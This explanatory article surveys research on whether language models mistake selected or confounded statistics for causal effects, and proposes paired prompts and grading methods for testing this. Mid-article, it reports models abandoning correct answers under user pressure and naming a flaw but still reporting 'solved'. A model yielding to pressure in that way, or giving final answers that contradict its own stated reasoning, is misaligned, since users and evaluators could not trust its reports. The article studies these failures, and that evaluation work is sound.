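One case in the survivorship category is debatable. The story describes Germany's hyperinflation in the early 1920s, and the claim is that the government caused it by creating money to cover its deficits. All six models accepted the claim. The official answer is to reject it, because the story covers only the policy Germany followed and no alternatives. But a model can draw on what economists know about money and inflation in other countries, so rejecting the claim looks like an overcorrection.

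Another case that all six models got wrong is more convincing. A character in the story correctly points out that regression to the mean might explain the results of a training programme. The models treated this as settling whether the programme worked, but people might have improved because of both regression to the mean and the programme, and only a control group could show how much the programme contributed.

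### Changing an answer under pressure

Someone who already believes in a bold strategy may argue with a model that advises against it. Geng and colleagues tested how models respond to this kind of pressure by challenging their answers to 304 cases:

| Model | Right at first | Right after pressure | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100% |
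| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

The corrections are less impressive than they seem, because a model that changes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always gets the right one. Changing answers is a sign of good judgment only if the model changes wrong answers much more often than right ones. GPT-5.2 did, but GPT-4 Turbo changed about a third of both its right and wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected all its mistakes, but it had made only about ten, and it also changed three-quarters of its right answers. GPT-3.5 improved because it started with many mistakes to correct.

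Chang and Geng found much smaller effects in another experiment. In 1,000 cases, they followed each model's first answer with a confident but incorrect causal claim. The accuracy of five models fell by only 4 to 9 percentage points. GPT-3.5, which had improved under pressure in the other experiment, fell from 92.4% to 83.6%. How far a model yields to pressure seems to depend heavily on the cases and on how the user argues, so it would be wrong to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

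### Naming a flaw without acting on it

Geng and colleagues also used 1,000 cases with traps to test whether models' final answers account for the flaws they identify. Five models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of the cases. But in 48% to 55% of all 1,000 cases, they named the flaw and then gave a final answer that didn't account for it. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw most often, but its final answer didn't account for the flaw it had named in 49.5% of all cases.

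In one example, countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates. GPT-4o acknowledged that national wealth could explain both, but still concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship". If "positive relationship" means that eating chocolate produces laureates, the conclusion doesn't account for national wealth. If it only means that the two are correlated, the conclusion is true but doesn't answer the question.

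Some models behaved similarly in the car-wash test, but the figure of about half is hard to reconcile with other results. Chang and Geng tested the same five models on 1,000 cases from a set with the same name, CausalL2, and found that 92% to 99% of their answers were right before any pressure. A model that endorsed an invalid claim in half of the cases could be right in at most half. The two experiments probably used different standards. A model that said no without asking for the missing information might count as right in one and as failing to follow through in the other. If so, the models gave bad advice in far fewer than half of the cases.

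### Cases that models helped to check

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped validate the cases in CausalT5k, and Geng and colleagues then tested models from both families. Human contributors wrote about 920 initial cases. The two models checked whether each had a sound structure, a correct answer and a realistic story. Language models used the highly rated cases as examples to write thousands more, and the rest went back for revision. A new case reached the human reviewers only if two models agreed on its structure and its answer.

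CausalT5k may therefore have a selection problem of its own. Its scores measure how models perform on cases whose official answers other models had accepted. If a case confuses a model, the model is less likely to agree with the official answer, so the case is less likely to enter the test unchanged. A causal diagram would have an arrow from the outcome (whether models get a case right) to selection.

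This would make models look better than they are, and would probably give the biggest boost to the two models that did the checking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest rate of rung collapse, but that doesn't prove the filter is responsible. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which are from the same family as GPT-4o, have some of the highest rates. The filter may also have removed cases whose official answers were wrong, which would make the scores more accurate.

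Researchers could measure the effect by having people write and check a new set of cases without using language models. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage over the other models shrank on those cases, the filter probably contributed to that advantage.

### Colliders when the model knows the structure

Models do much better when the prompt tells them what causes what. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave four models the same problems that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. In one problem, big cities and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students and models estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely one of these was based on information about the others.

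Social mobility is a collider here because big cities and low interest in religion both cause it. If a society is known to have high mobility, learning that it has big cities should make low interest in religion less likely, because the cities already account for the mobility. Psychologists call this explaining away, and the ear, nose and throat clinic was another example. But if the society's mobility is unknown, learning about the cities should not change the estimate for religion.

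People tend to explain away too little on such problems, and they mistakenly treat one cause as evidence for the other even when they know nothing about the effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite and rated one cause as more likely when the other was present.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most of them explained away more strongly than people and correctly treated the causes as independent when they had no information about the effect. When the researchers replaced the variables' names with random strings of characters and added irrelevant sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. Many other models were less consistent, but asking them to reason step by step usually helped.

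Explaining away more strongly isn't always better, however. The problems don't say how common the causes are or how reliably they work, so there is no single correct answer. Dettki and colleagues describe participants' judgments with a formula which, when the causes are equally strong, becomes:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

Here n is the number of stated causes that are present, m is the strength of each cause, and b is the chance that something else produces the effect. Suppose each of two causes is present half the time. If the causes always work and nothing else produces the effect (m = 1, b = 0), then among cases with the effect, the probability that one cause is present is 100% when the other is absent and 50% when the other is present. If the causes are weaker and something else produces the effect more often (m = 0.5, b = 0.4), the drop is smaller, from 64% to 55%.

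The students' estimates fell by about 10 points. That drop would be reasonable for someone who thinks many other things affect social mobility, as they surely do. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, and that this may partly explain why people and models differed. This omission can't explain why people treated independent causes as evidence for each other, so the models' advantage there is clearer.

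These results bear on selection because looking only at cases with an effect is the same as selecting on a collider. They show that many models can reason well about the selected cases once they know the structure, but not that a model would discover the structure itself, which CausalPitfalls suggests is often harder. They also don't show that a model would avoid a causal mistake. For example, it might correctly estimate that clinic visitors without ear infections are more likely to have throat infections, and then advise people that preventing ear infections would cause throat infections.

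### Scores for newer models

*CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on data-science problems and includes more recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable. On problems with a collider, 11 of the 12 models scored 100%, and the average was 97.2%. Older models averaged 17.3% on selection bias in *CausalPitfalls*, even with code. But the two tests have different problems and scoring, and the 97.2% comes from only three realistic exams.

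A high score on colliders also doesn't guarantee a high score on other causal problems. On 27 realistic exams involving an instrument (a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment), the same 12 models averaged 51.8%. GPT-6 scored 95.2% and Fable 47.6%.

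## Building a paired test of the distinction

In most existing tests, the items differ in topic, numbers and wording as well as in whether the evidence supports a causal claim, so a wrong answer could come from any of these differences. A paired test uses two prompts that differ only in one feature that should change the answer, so a model that reliably gets both right must be responding to that feature.

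### Four prompts about one company

The feature can be the question, the way cases came to be in each group, or the role of a clause. The set below tests all three, starting from this prompt:

> A company has 400 employees. Each employee chose whether to take an evening course, and half of them took it. The company's training records list the employees who took the course. A year later, the company promoted 100 people, 80 of whom had taken the course. Would taking the course make an employee there more likely to be promoted? Answer "yes", "no" or "the information doesn't settle it".

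Each of the other prompts makes one change to it:

| Prompt | Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | None | The information doesn't settle it |
| Prediction | The question becomes "Is an employee who took the course more likely to have got a promotion than one who didn't?" | Yes |
| Lottery | "Each employee chose whether to take it" becomes "The company drew lots to decide who took it" | Yes |
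| Rule | "The company's training records list" becomes "The company's promotion rules favour" | Yes |

"Of the people it promoted" is a selection condition, but the prompt gives enough information to calculate the promotion rates for employees who did and didn't take the course. Of the 200 who took it, 80 (40%) were promoted, compared with 20 (10%) of the other 200. These rates answer the prediction prompt but not the choice prompt, because ambitious employees may be more likely both to take a course and to get promoted. A warning about correlation and causation is the wrong reply to the prediction prompt, which isn't about whether the course causes promotions.

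The difference between 40% and 10% in the lottery prompt is good evidence of an effect, as in the earlier grant lottery example. The sentence about promoted people is the same as before, so a model that has learned to distrust every statistic about successful people will get this prompt wrong.

The rule prompt tests the clause itself. In the training records, "the employees who took the course" identifies a group of people, but in the promotion rules it gives a reason for favouring someone. The correct answer follows from the rule, so it should still be "yes" if the tester deletes the figures. The earlier checks on a sentence can confirm that a change of wording has changed what a clause does.

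A model that always said "yes" would get three of the four prompts right. It would pass none of the three pairs, because each pairs one of those prompts with the choice prompt, which it would get wrong. To make "yes" a worse guess, the tester can write a second set in which only 20 of the 100 promoted people took the course and the promotion rules count against those who did. The correct answer to those three prompts then becomes "no".

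Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *CausalFlip*. In one of their examples, the monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answer is "no" to whether umbrella sales cause the jams, and "yes" to whether the monsoon causes both. A model could learn which form of question gets which answer, so they added events such as typing practice and typing speed, for which the answers are reversed. They also phrased half the items as statements. Their test includes colliders, but it puts one item from each pair in the training data and scores only the other, so it can't show how often a model gets both right.

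A model can also succeed by looking for a phrase such as "drew lots" if it appears only where the answer is causal. To guard against this, another version could say that employees chose whether to take the course and that the company drew lots for parking spaces. The correct answer would again be that the information doesn't settle whether the course had an effect.

### Same evidence, different question

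Kong and Li built 49 pairs in which the evidence is identical word for word and only the causal question changes. In one pair, researchers send households randomly assigned letters about installing a smart meter, to learn how meters affect electricity use. This method works only if the letters affect electricity use through the meters alone. But the letters also contain tips on saving energy, and electricity use fell by 4.6% among households that couldn't install a meter.

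That result counts against the assumption that the tips have no effect of their own, so the correct label is "Challenges". The other prompt asks whether the letters affect electricity use by putting pressure on landlords to renovate. The result doesn't bear on that, so the correct label is "Wrong Target". The other two labels are "Favors" and "Unresolved". Two reviewers who hadn't seen the official labels agreed with each other on 95 of the 98 prompts.

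Kong and Li mainly studied what three small models represented internally. They trained a simple classifier on 144 other examples to predict the correct label from a model's internal activity just before the model would answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier labelled 67 of the 98 prompts correctly but got both prompts right in only 21 of the 49 pairs. It also got both right in 21 pairs with Qwen3-8B, and in 18 with Llama-3.1-8B.

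When the researchers instead took the option that Qwen2.5 itself rated most likely, only four pairs were right, compared with about three expected from guessing among four options. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about the distinction that was mostly missing from its answers, though this doesn't show that the model ever uses the information. Only five of the pairs concern colliders, so the results provide little evidence about selection in particular.

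The study also shows that scoring prompts one at a time can be misleading. When the classifier saw the evidence without the question, its average accuracy across the three correct labels was 49.8%, well above the 33% it would get by always giving the same label. It got no pairs right, and couldn't have, because without the question the two prompts in a pair are identical.

But a low score on pairs doesn't prove that a model treats both prompts alike. With Qwen2.5, the classifier was right on 61% of the prompts where the evidence was relevant and 76% of those where it wasn't. If its errors on the two kinds of prompt were unrelated, it would get both right in about 23 pairs, close to the actual 21. A tester has to look at the wrong answers to find out what went wrong.

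### Scoring the pairs

The counts in this table are invented. They show how two models might answer the choice and lottery prompts from 100 sets:

| Choice prompt | Lottery prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't settle it (right) | Yes (right) | 46 | 44 |
| Yes | Yes (right) | 30 | 44 |
| Doesn't settle it (right) | Doesn't settle it | 20 | 10 |
| Yes | Doesn't settle it | 4 | 2 |

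Both models answer 142 of the 200 prompts correctly, or 71%. Their both-right rates, 46% and 44%, are also similar. But Model A makes a false causal claim on 34% of the choice prompts and overcorrects on 24% of the lottery prompts, while Model B's rates are 46% and 12%. A developer would need to correct different faults in the two models, so a tester should report all three rates.

To judge whether Model B is more prone to false causal claims than Model A, the tester needs to know how often the two models go wrong on the same prompt. Suppose that both make the false claim on 28 of the choice prompts, only Model A does on 6, only Model B does on 18, and neither does on 48. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) recommends McNemar's test for models that answer the same prompts. This test uses only the 24 prompts on which the models differ. If the models were equally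 prone to the error, each of those prompts would be equally likely to have tripped up either model. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then be 2.3%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A standard test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a probability of about 8%.

A tester can also work out in advance how many prompts to write. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, Kotawala's formula for the number of prompts comes to:

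N = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

Here g is the true difference between the models' error rates and d is the share of prompts on which one makes the error and the other doesn't. With g = 0.12 and d = 0.24, as in the example, the tester needs about 123 prompts. Detecting a difference half as large, with the same d, would take about 515.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but a model that misunderstands one rewording of the company story will probably misunderstand the others. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of neighbouring pairs of models that a well-known test couldn't reliably rank rose from four out of nine to six. The three pairs in a set also share the choice prompt, so one mistake on that prompt fails all three. The tester should therefore resample whole sets when estimating a margin of error.

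### Multiple choice and free advice

People who want advice rarely offer a model three options, so the tester should also rewrite each prompt as an open request. For example, an employee who hasn't taken the course might ask whether to pay $2,000 for it to improve their chance of promotion. The prompt includes a price because a model could sensibly recommend a free course without treating it as a cause of promotion.

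Free-text and multiple-choice versions of a test can give different results. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems six medical cases in both formats, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed. Systems passed only in free text in ten of these, and only in multiple choice in the other six. Six of the ten came from a single case about the neck. Some verdicts might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the same format, so a tester should run each version several times.

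The order of the options can also affect accuracy. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a small model, Gemma 4B, repeatedly chose option B when the correct answer was C, though it usually gave the right answer in free text. Shuffling the options raised its accuracy to the free-text level.

A model may also state a problem and then choose an option that ignores it. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each pair containing one solvable problem and one that was physically impossible. Every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Claude models together failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of 90 trials. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". A model might similarly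 mention that employees chose the course for themselves and then answer "yes" to the choice prompt, so the tester should record both the explanation and the final answer.

Yang and Wang's results also suggest that the wording of the options can affect the answers. They retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. The option "the information doesn't settle it" could similarly reduce false causal claims but increase overcorrection. The tester should word this option the same way in every prompt, then repeat the test with at least one other wording.

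To compare a factual question with a request for advice, a test must include the same statistics in both. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* gave models statistics and asked whether they demonstrated causation, then presented the same situation without the statistics as a practical request, such as a company's wish to introduce generative AI. If a model is less cautious in response to the practical request, the reason could be the request for help or the missing statistics.

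### Grading free text

The grader should only have to decide whether a response claims that the course would help, claims that it wouldn't, or leaves the matter open, rather than judge its reasoning. The tester then compares that classification with an answer fixed in advance, which keeps the grader's own causal mistakes out of the score. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that a model comparing responses with a reference answer agreed with human graders better than a model judging without one.

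Some grading scales are unsuitable because they reward caution whether or not it is right. On the 0-to-3 scale in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a response can earn a 3 by mentioning the need for a control group. In the lottery prompt, the employees who lost the draw are already a control group, so a response that asked for one would be overcorrecting but might still score high. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) is more useful. It gives 2 out of 5 to an answer that confuses association with the effect of an intervention, and 4 to one that makes supported causal claims and states their main limitations. Its low scores mostly describe claims that go too far, so a tester would need to add a low score for rejecting a sound claim.

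People don't always agree about what counts as a causal claim. In *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations* (2026), annotators' agreement was 85% on messages that a classifier had labelled non-causal but only 71% on those it had labelled causal. At least two people should therefore grade a sample of responses, without knowing which model wrote them. Agreement among several language models is not a substitute, because models trained on similar text may agree and still be wrong, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

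A model that grades the rest will make errors, but the tester can often correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, this grader will accept 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them. The tester can estimate the grader's two rates from responses that people have also graded, and then recover the true figure:

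(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

But the rates may differ between models. Suppose a second model is right only 40% of the time but writes such persuasive wrong answers that the grader accepts half of them. The grader then accepts 66% of its answers. Correcting that with the first model's rates gives 60%, so the worse model seems better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one correction between models can reverse a comparison in this way while making the result look very certain. People should therefore grade a sample of answers from each model.

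### Familiar examples and leading questions

The standard examples of survivorship bias may appear many times in a model's training data, so the model could be answering them from memory. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared famous probability puzzles with disguised versions that had the same structure. Models were nearly perfect on most of the famous puzzles, but their accuracy on the disguised versions was more than 20% lower on average. The study also altered the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant should switch doors. In the altered version, switching was wrong, but several models still recommended it.

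Familiar wording can also lead to overcorrection. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that looked like riddles but had straightforward answers. All nine did worse on these than on genuine riddles, often because they gave a clever answer when the obvious one was right. They may have memorised some of the genuine riddles, which would exaggerate the difference. A lottery prompt that reads like a textbook exercise on survivorship bias could similarly get the textbook warning even where it doesn't apply. Testers should write new stories and keep most of them private so that they don't end up in training data. Sharma and colleagues published only four of their 32 cases.

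A preliminary question can change how a model interprets the next one, so first asking how the employees got onto the course, to check that the model has understood, could affect its answer to the choice prompt. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) found this effect in models that had to act on instructions from someone with a different view of a scene. Some models correctly described what that person could see when asked, but the question led them to interpret a later instruction from their own point of view. The paper recommends running every prompt with and without the preliminary question. For the choice prompt, the version without it is closer to what a real user would write.

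### When the tester selects the cases

If a tester drops the prompts on which a model miscalculated the 40% and 10%, the score describes only the prompts where the arithmetic was right. This keeps poor arithmetic from counting as causal confusion, but it makes correct arithmetic a selection condition.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect of such a filter on a different kind of test, which checks whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. One method is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Some studies report results only for problems that the model originally answered correctly.

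Pan and Pan gave the model GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, and then gave it each problem again with one intermediate value changed. It reached the new correct answer in 507 cases, or 50.7%. Among the 515 problems it had got right originally, it did so in 299, or 58.1%. If C means that the original answer was right and A means that the answer to the changed problem was right, the gap is:

(P(A and C) − P(A) P(C)) ÷ P(C) = (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) ÷ 0.515 = 0.074

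The gap would be zero if A and C were unrelated. Problems with fewer steps tend to be easier in both versions, which accounts for 42.8% of the gap. The rest is unexplained. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points, and two of those gaps could easily be due to chance.

Correctness could also be a collider. A model might get an answer right by following its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut, so keeping only correct answers could create an association between the two. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main experiments, so their results don't show that this happened. Keeping only correct answers did raise their score, but whether that score measures faithfulness is debatable. The model solved each changed problem from scratch, so its success may mostly reflect skill at arithmetic.

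They advise using every case when the outcome is known for all of them, as it is for the four prompts. A filter can still suit a narrower question. Yang and Wang wanted to know whether models that can solve a problem also notice when it is impossible. So when they compared two versions of a model, they also looked at only the pairs whose valid problem both versions had solved, so that the problems were the same for both versions.

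Even if a model makes fewer false causal claims on the prompts that pass the filter, its correct arithmetic on them may not be the cause. Those prompts may have been easier to understand, so better arithmetic might not reduce the false claims at all. To find out, the tester could state the 40% and 10% in a randomly chosen half of the prompts and see whether the model makes fewer false claims there.

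## Checking advice on policy

A government that runs a voluntary job-training programme faces the same problem as the company with the evening course. Suppose that a year after the programme, 70% of participants have jobs, compared with 50% of other people who were unemployed at the start. An official asks a language model whether to expand the programme, and it replies:

> Participants are 20 percentage points more likely to have a job. Offering the programme to another 10,000 people would therefore put about 2,000 more of them in work.

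The 20 points are the difference between people who chose to enrol and people who didn't, but the reply treats them as the effect of enrolling. The two groups may have differed before the programme began. Suppose that 80% of participants were highly motivated to find work, compared with 30% of the others, and that the programme made no difference to anyone:

| | Participants | Others |
|---|---|---|
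| Motivated | 800 people, 624 employed (78%) | 300 people, 234 employed (78%) |
| Less motivated | 200 people, 76 employed (38%) | 700 people, 266 employed (38%) |
| All | 1,000 people, 700 employed (70%) | 1,000 people, 500 employed (50%) |

Motivation is a confounder here, and it accounts for the whole gap:

(0.80 − 0.30) × (0.78 − 0.38) = 0.20

Another 10,000 places would then put nobody in work.

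But the official's figures don't show that this happened. If motivated people were only 20 points more likely to find work, motivation would account for 10 points of the 20-point gap and the programme for the other 10. The gap could also understate the programme's effect, for example if caseworkers sent the people with the worst prospects, so that only 30% of participants were motivated, compared with 80% of the others. If motivation still made a 40-point difference, then without the programme participants would have done 20 points worse than the others, so the programme must have added 40 points. Telling the official that the programme doesn't work would therefore be an overcorrection.

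A better reply would be:

> These figures don't show how much the programme helps, because the people who enrolled may have been more likely to find work anyway. How were they chosen? If more people apply than you can train, you could draw lots for the places and compare applicants who won one with those who didn't. If you have to decide sooner, you could compare participants with non-participants who had similar work histories, but the result would be less certain.

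This reply depends on how many participants would have jobs by now if they hadn't enrolled. In the table, that figure is 70%, the same as the share who do have jobs. Comparing participants before and after the programme wouldn't give this figure, because they were all unemployed at the start and some would have found work anyway, much as low test scores rise through regression to the mean.

Whether to expand the training also depends on who would take the extra places. If the keenest people have already enrolled, newcomers might gain more or less from it than those people did.

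### Finding out what a programme does

An adviser can rarely look up a trial of the programme in question. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have run randomised trials on fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job-training programmes in the United States. The study also suggests that good records can sometimes replace a trial.

One study used tax records to train a machine-learning model on people who hadn't enrolled in a programme. The model then predicted what each participant would have earned without the programme, based on work history, demographics and neighbourhood. The difference between actual and predicted earnings was the estimated effect. These estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the results of 37 randomised trials.

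The correlation alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because it would be just as high if every estimate were $5,000 too high. The typical error from bias was about $1,700 a year, compared with about $4,000 and $4,500 for two older methods on the same trials. With chance error included, the typical error was about $2,100, roughly the same as for the trials themselves.

Chetty and colleagues accept that they do not observe motivation and that it may still bias their estimates. They use the trials to measure how large this bias usually is, rather than assuming it is zero. Long work histories were important to the improvement, perhaps because they reflect some of the differences in motivation. The approach needs data on whatever determines who takes part. They note that similar methods performed badly on Facebook advertisements, where researchers lacked the bidding information that helped determine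 who saw the ads.

The trials also suggest that training sometimes works, with estimated effects ranging from a loss of $1,188 a year to a gain of $27,303. Effects can vary a lot even within one programme. A trial of Year Up United found a gain of $9,627 for people who enrolled in 2013 and 2014, but Chetty and colleagues estimate gains of $5,198 for those who enrolled in 2007 and $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017. When a model cites a trial, its answer should therefore include which people and years the trial covered.

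They also find larger effects in programmes that placed more trainees in jobs in the industry they had trained for. This is an association between programmes, so advice to increase placements needs the same check. The pattern also appears among the sites and years of Year Up United, which makes it more persuasive. But thriving employers in a city might both hire more trainees and pay them better, in which case pushing programmes in a weaker city to make more placements might achieve less.

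### When the selected statistic is enough

Some policy questions don't require a causal answer. Suppose the official wants to know how many of next year's 1,000 participants will still need unemployment benefits a year after the programme. If people continue to enrol in the same way and the job market stays the same, the answer is about 300, because 30% of past participants had no job. The official can make this forecast without knowing whether the programme helped the other 70%.

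The figures can also help an employment office decide whom to call. If it has time to phone 200 people, it will reach about 100 without jobs by calling people who didn't take part, but only about 60 by calling participants. A model that refused to recommend calling non-participants because of confounding would be overcorrecting.

A forecast like this can fail when a policy changes who is in the group. If the government made the programme compulsory for everyone in the table, 55% of participants would be motivated, and 60% would have jobs:

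0.55 × 0.78 + 0.45 × 0.38 = 0.60

About 400 of every 1,000 participants would then need benefits, a third more than the official budgeted for, although the programme would be no worse than before.

Targeting also becomes a causal question when the aim is to give places to the people who would benefit most. The people least likely to find work are not necessarily the ones training would help most. If training raised employment by 10 percentage points among motivated people and 2 points among the rest, 100 places would put ten more people in work in the first group and two in the second. The official might still prefer the second group to reduce disparities, but can't tell from unemployment rates alone how many fewer people would find work as a result.

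### Direct studies of policy advice

No published study appears to have tested whether language models mistake a selected statistic for an effect when they advise on public policy, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

The closest study is *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, which compared questions about statistics with requests for practical advice on adopting generative AI. The four models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were suitably cautious in 92% to 100% of their answers to the questions but only 7% to 18% of their answers to the requests.

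Five of the six requests left out the statistics, which may explain much of the drop, because the models had no figure to misread. The sixth included a figure, a 40% fall in report-writing time at another firm, and 34 of the 40 responses to it were cautious. But it also asked how to judge the matter, which invites more caution than a request for a plan. The study therefore doesn't show whether models ignore a selection problem when a request contains one and asks for a plan.

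*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* is a 2025 study in which experts compared recommendations on China's social security by models and by human researchers, without knowing which were which, and commented freely on the strengths and weaknesses of each. Such comments can show whether a recommendation impresses experts, but an impressive recommendation could still rest on a misread statistic.

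*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair failing systems, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward. In one type of problem, a selection mechanism had filtered the records, and the agent could run up to 15 experiments before recommending a fix. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 58% of these cases, GPT-6 Astra in 56% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 50%. A fix counted as a success only if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement, so some failures may have come from choosing the wrong dose rather than from trusting the filtered records. The results also provide little evidence about cases where an official has only the records and can't run experiments before deciding.

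The job-training case could be a more direct test if the tester wrote a choice version and a lottery version, like the pair about the evening course. In the lottery version, a gain of about 2,000 jobs would be a reasonable estimate for 10,000 similar applicants, so a model that warned against that estimate would be overcorrecting.

### Simulating the public's response

Researchers also ask models to play members of the public and respond to a proposed measure. The researcher decides which version of the measure each simulated person receives, as in a randomised experiment. But *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is more like an observational study, because the model infers from the measure what sort of person would receive it.

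Suppose two prompts describe the same unemployed woman of 40, but one says that she took the training programme and the other says that she didn't. A real woman would have been motivated or not before she heard of the programme, whereas the model fills in the simulated woman's motivation after reading whether she enrolled. If the people who enrol are usually motivated in the model's training text, the model will tend to make her motivated in the first version and less so in the second.

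Lin and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Let L be the details in the prompt, A the version of the measure, X all the person's traits and Y the response. E means an average. In a real experiment, the average response to version a is:

Σ E(Y | A=a, X, L) P(X | L), summing over the possible traits X.

In a simulated experiment, it is:

Σ E(Y | A=a, X, L) P(X | A=a, L).

The formulas differ only in the last term. A real experiment uses the same mix of people for both versions, while a simulated one lets the mix depend on the version. If the programme does nothing and 55% of people like the woman in the prompt are motivated, a real experiment would find that 60% get jobs with or without it. A model that makes 80% of simulated participants motivated, but only 30% of simulated non-participants, would produce rates of 70% and 50%. The simulation would then seem to confirm the official's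 original figures, but it would repeat the first reply's mistake about what they mean.

To detect this problem, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated people about traits that the measure couldn't change, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between versions, the model has changed the people as well as the measure. They quantify the difference with a formula in which Z is the trait:

0.5 × Σ |P(Z | A=1, L) − P(Z | A=0, L)|

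The result is 0 if both groups have the same mix and 1 if they have nothing in common. For motivation in the example, it is 0.5 × (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.5. Small samples will differ slightly by chance, so a result just above 0 is weak evidence of a real difference. A low result can mislead if the trait has little to do with the response, since the groups could have the same racial mix and still differ in motivation.

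### What the simulations found

In the first experiment, Lin and colleagues specified only each simulated person's age and sex, which they took from real survey respondents. The person read a statement either for or against making border security a priority, and then said how much priority the US government should give to reducing illegal immigration. Lin and colleagues tested most of the six models with 100 people, simulating each person 30 times per statement.

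The supposedly fixed traits differed substantially between the two groups. Some of that difference may not have been an error, because the traits included opinions on other issues, such as how much priority to give terrorism, and a statement about national security could change a real person's opinion on that. Race and citizenship are better checks because a short statement can't change them.

The second experiment simulated people looking for a book or a film. An AI assistant discussed one title with them, positively or negatively, and they then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The supposedly fixed traits again differed between the groups, but the size of the difference varied widely between models. For films, the two smallest and oldest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, showed little difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more prone to the problem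 because they are better at inferring unstated details. However, Gemma-3-4B showed the largest difference in the immigration survey, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then tried to make the groups more alike by adding details to the prompts. After each version of the measure, they asked each simulated person about a detail such as their income. They picked one answer at random from all the responses and included it in the description for both versions, so the model could no longer infer a different income for each.

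In the immigration survey, the first details added to the descriptions of simulated people were region, income, education and marital status, which made the groups less alike in several models. Adding religion and attendance at religious services generally made the groups more alike, as did adding questions closely related to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. Researchers often describe simulated people only by ordinary demographics, and this result suggests that doing so could increase the bias.

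The additions worked less consistently for books and films, and GPT-OSS-20B barely improved. In both experiments, the estimated effect changed over the first few rounds and then stabilized. That suggests the early estimates partly reflected differences between the groups, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. The study tested whether the simulated groups were alike, not whether they responded to the measure as real people would.

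### An earlier experiment with prices

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 products at prices from zero to twice the usual amount. They also put similar questions to about 1,000 people. As the price rose, people became less likely to buy, while the simulated shoppers became more likely to buy at first and then less likely.

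The model also changed things that a price experiment should keep the same. When the current price was higher, it filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product. Those guesses would be sensible for a shop where the price happened to be high, but they are mistakes if the question is what would happen if that shop raised the price of one product.

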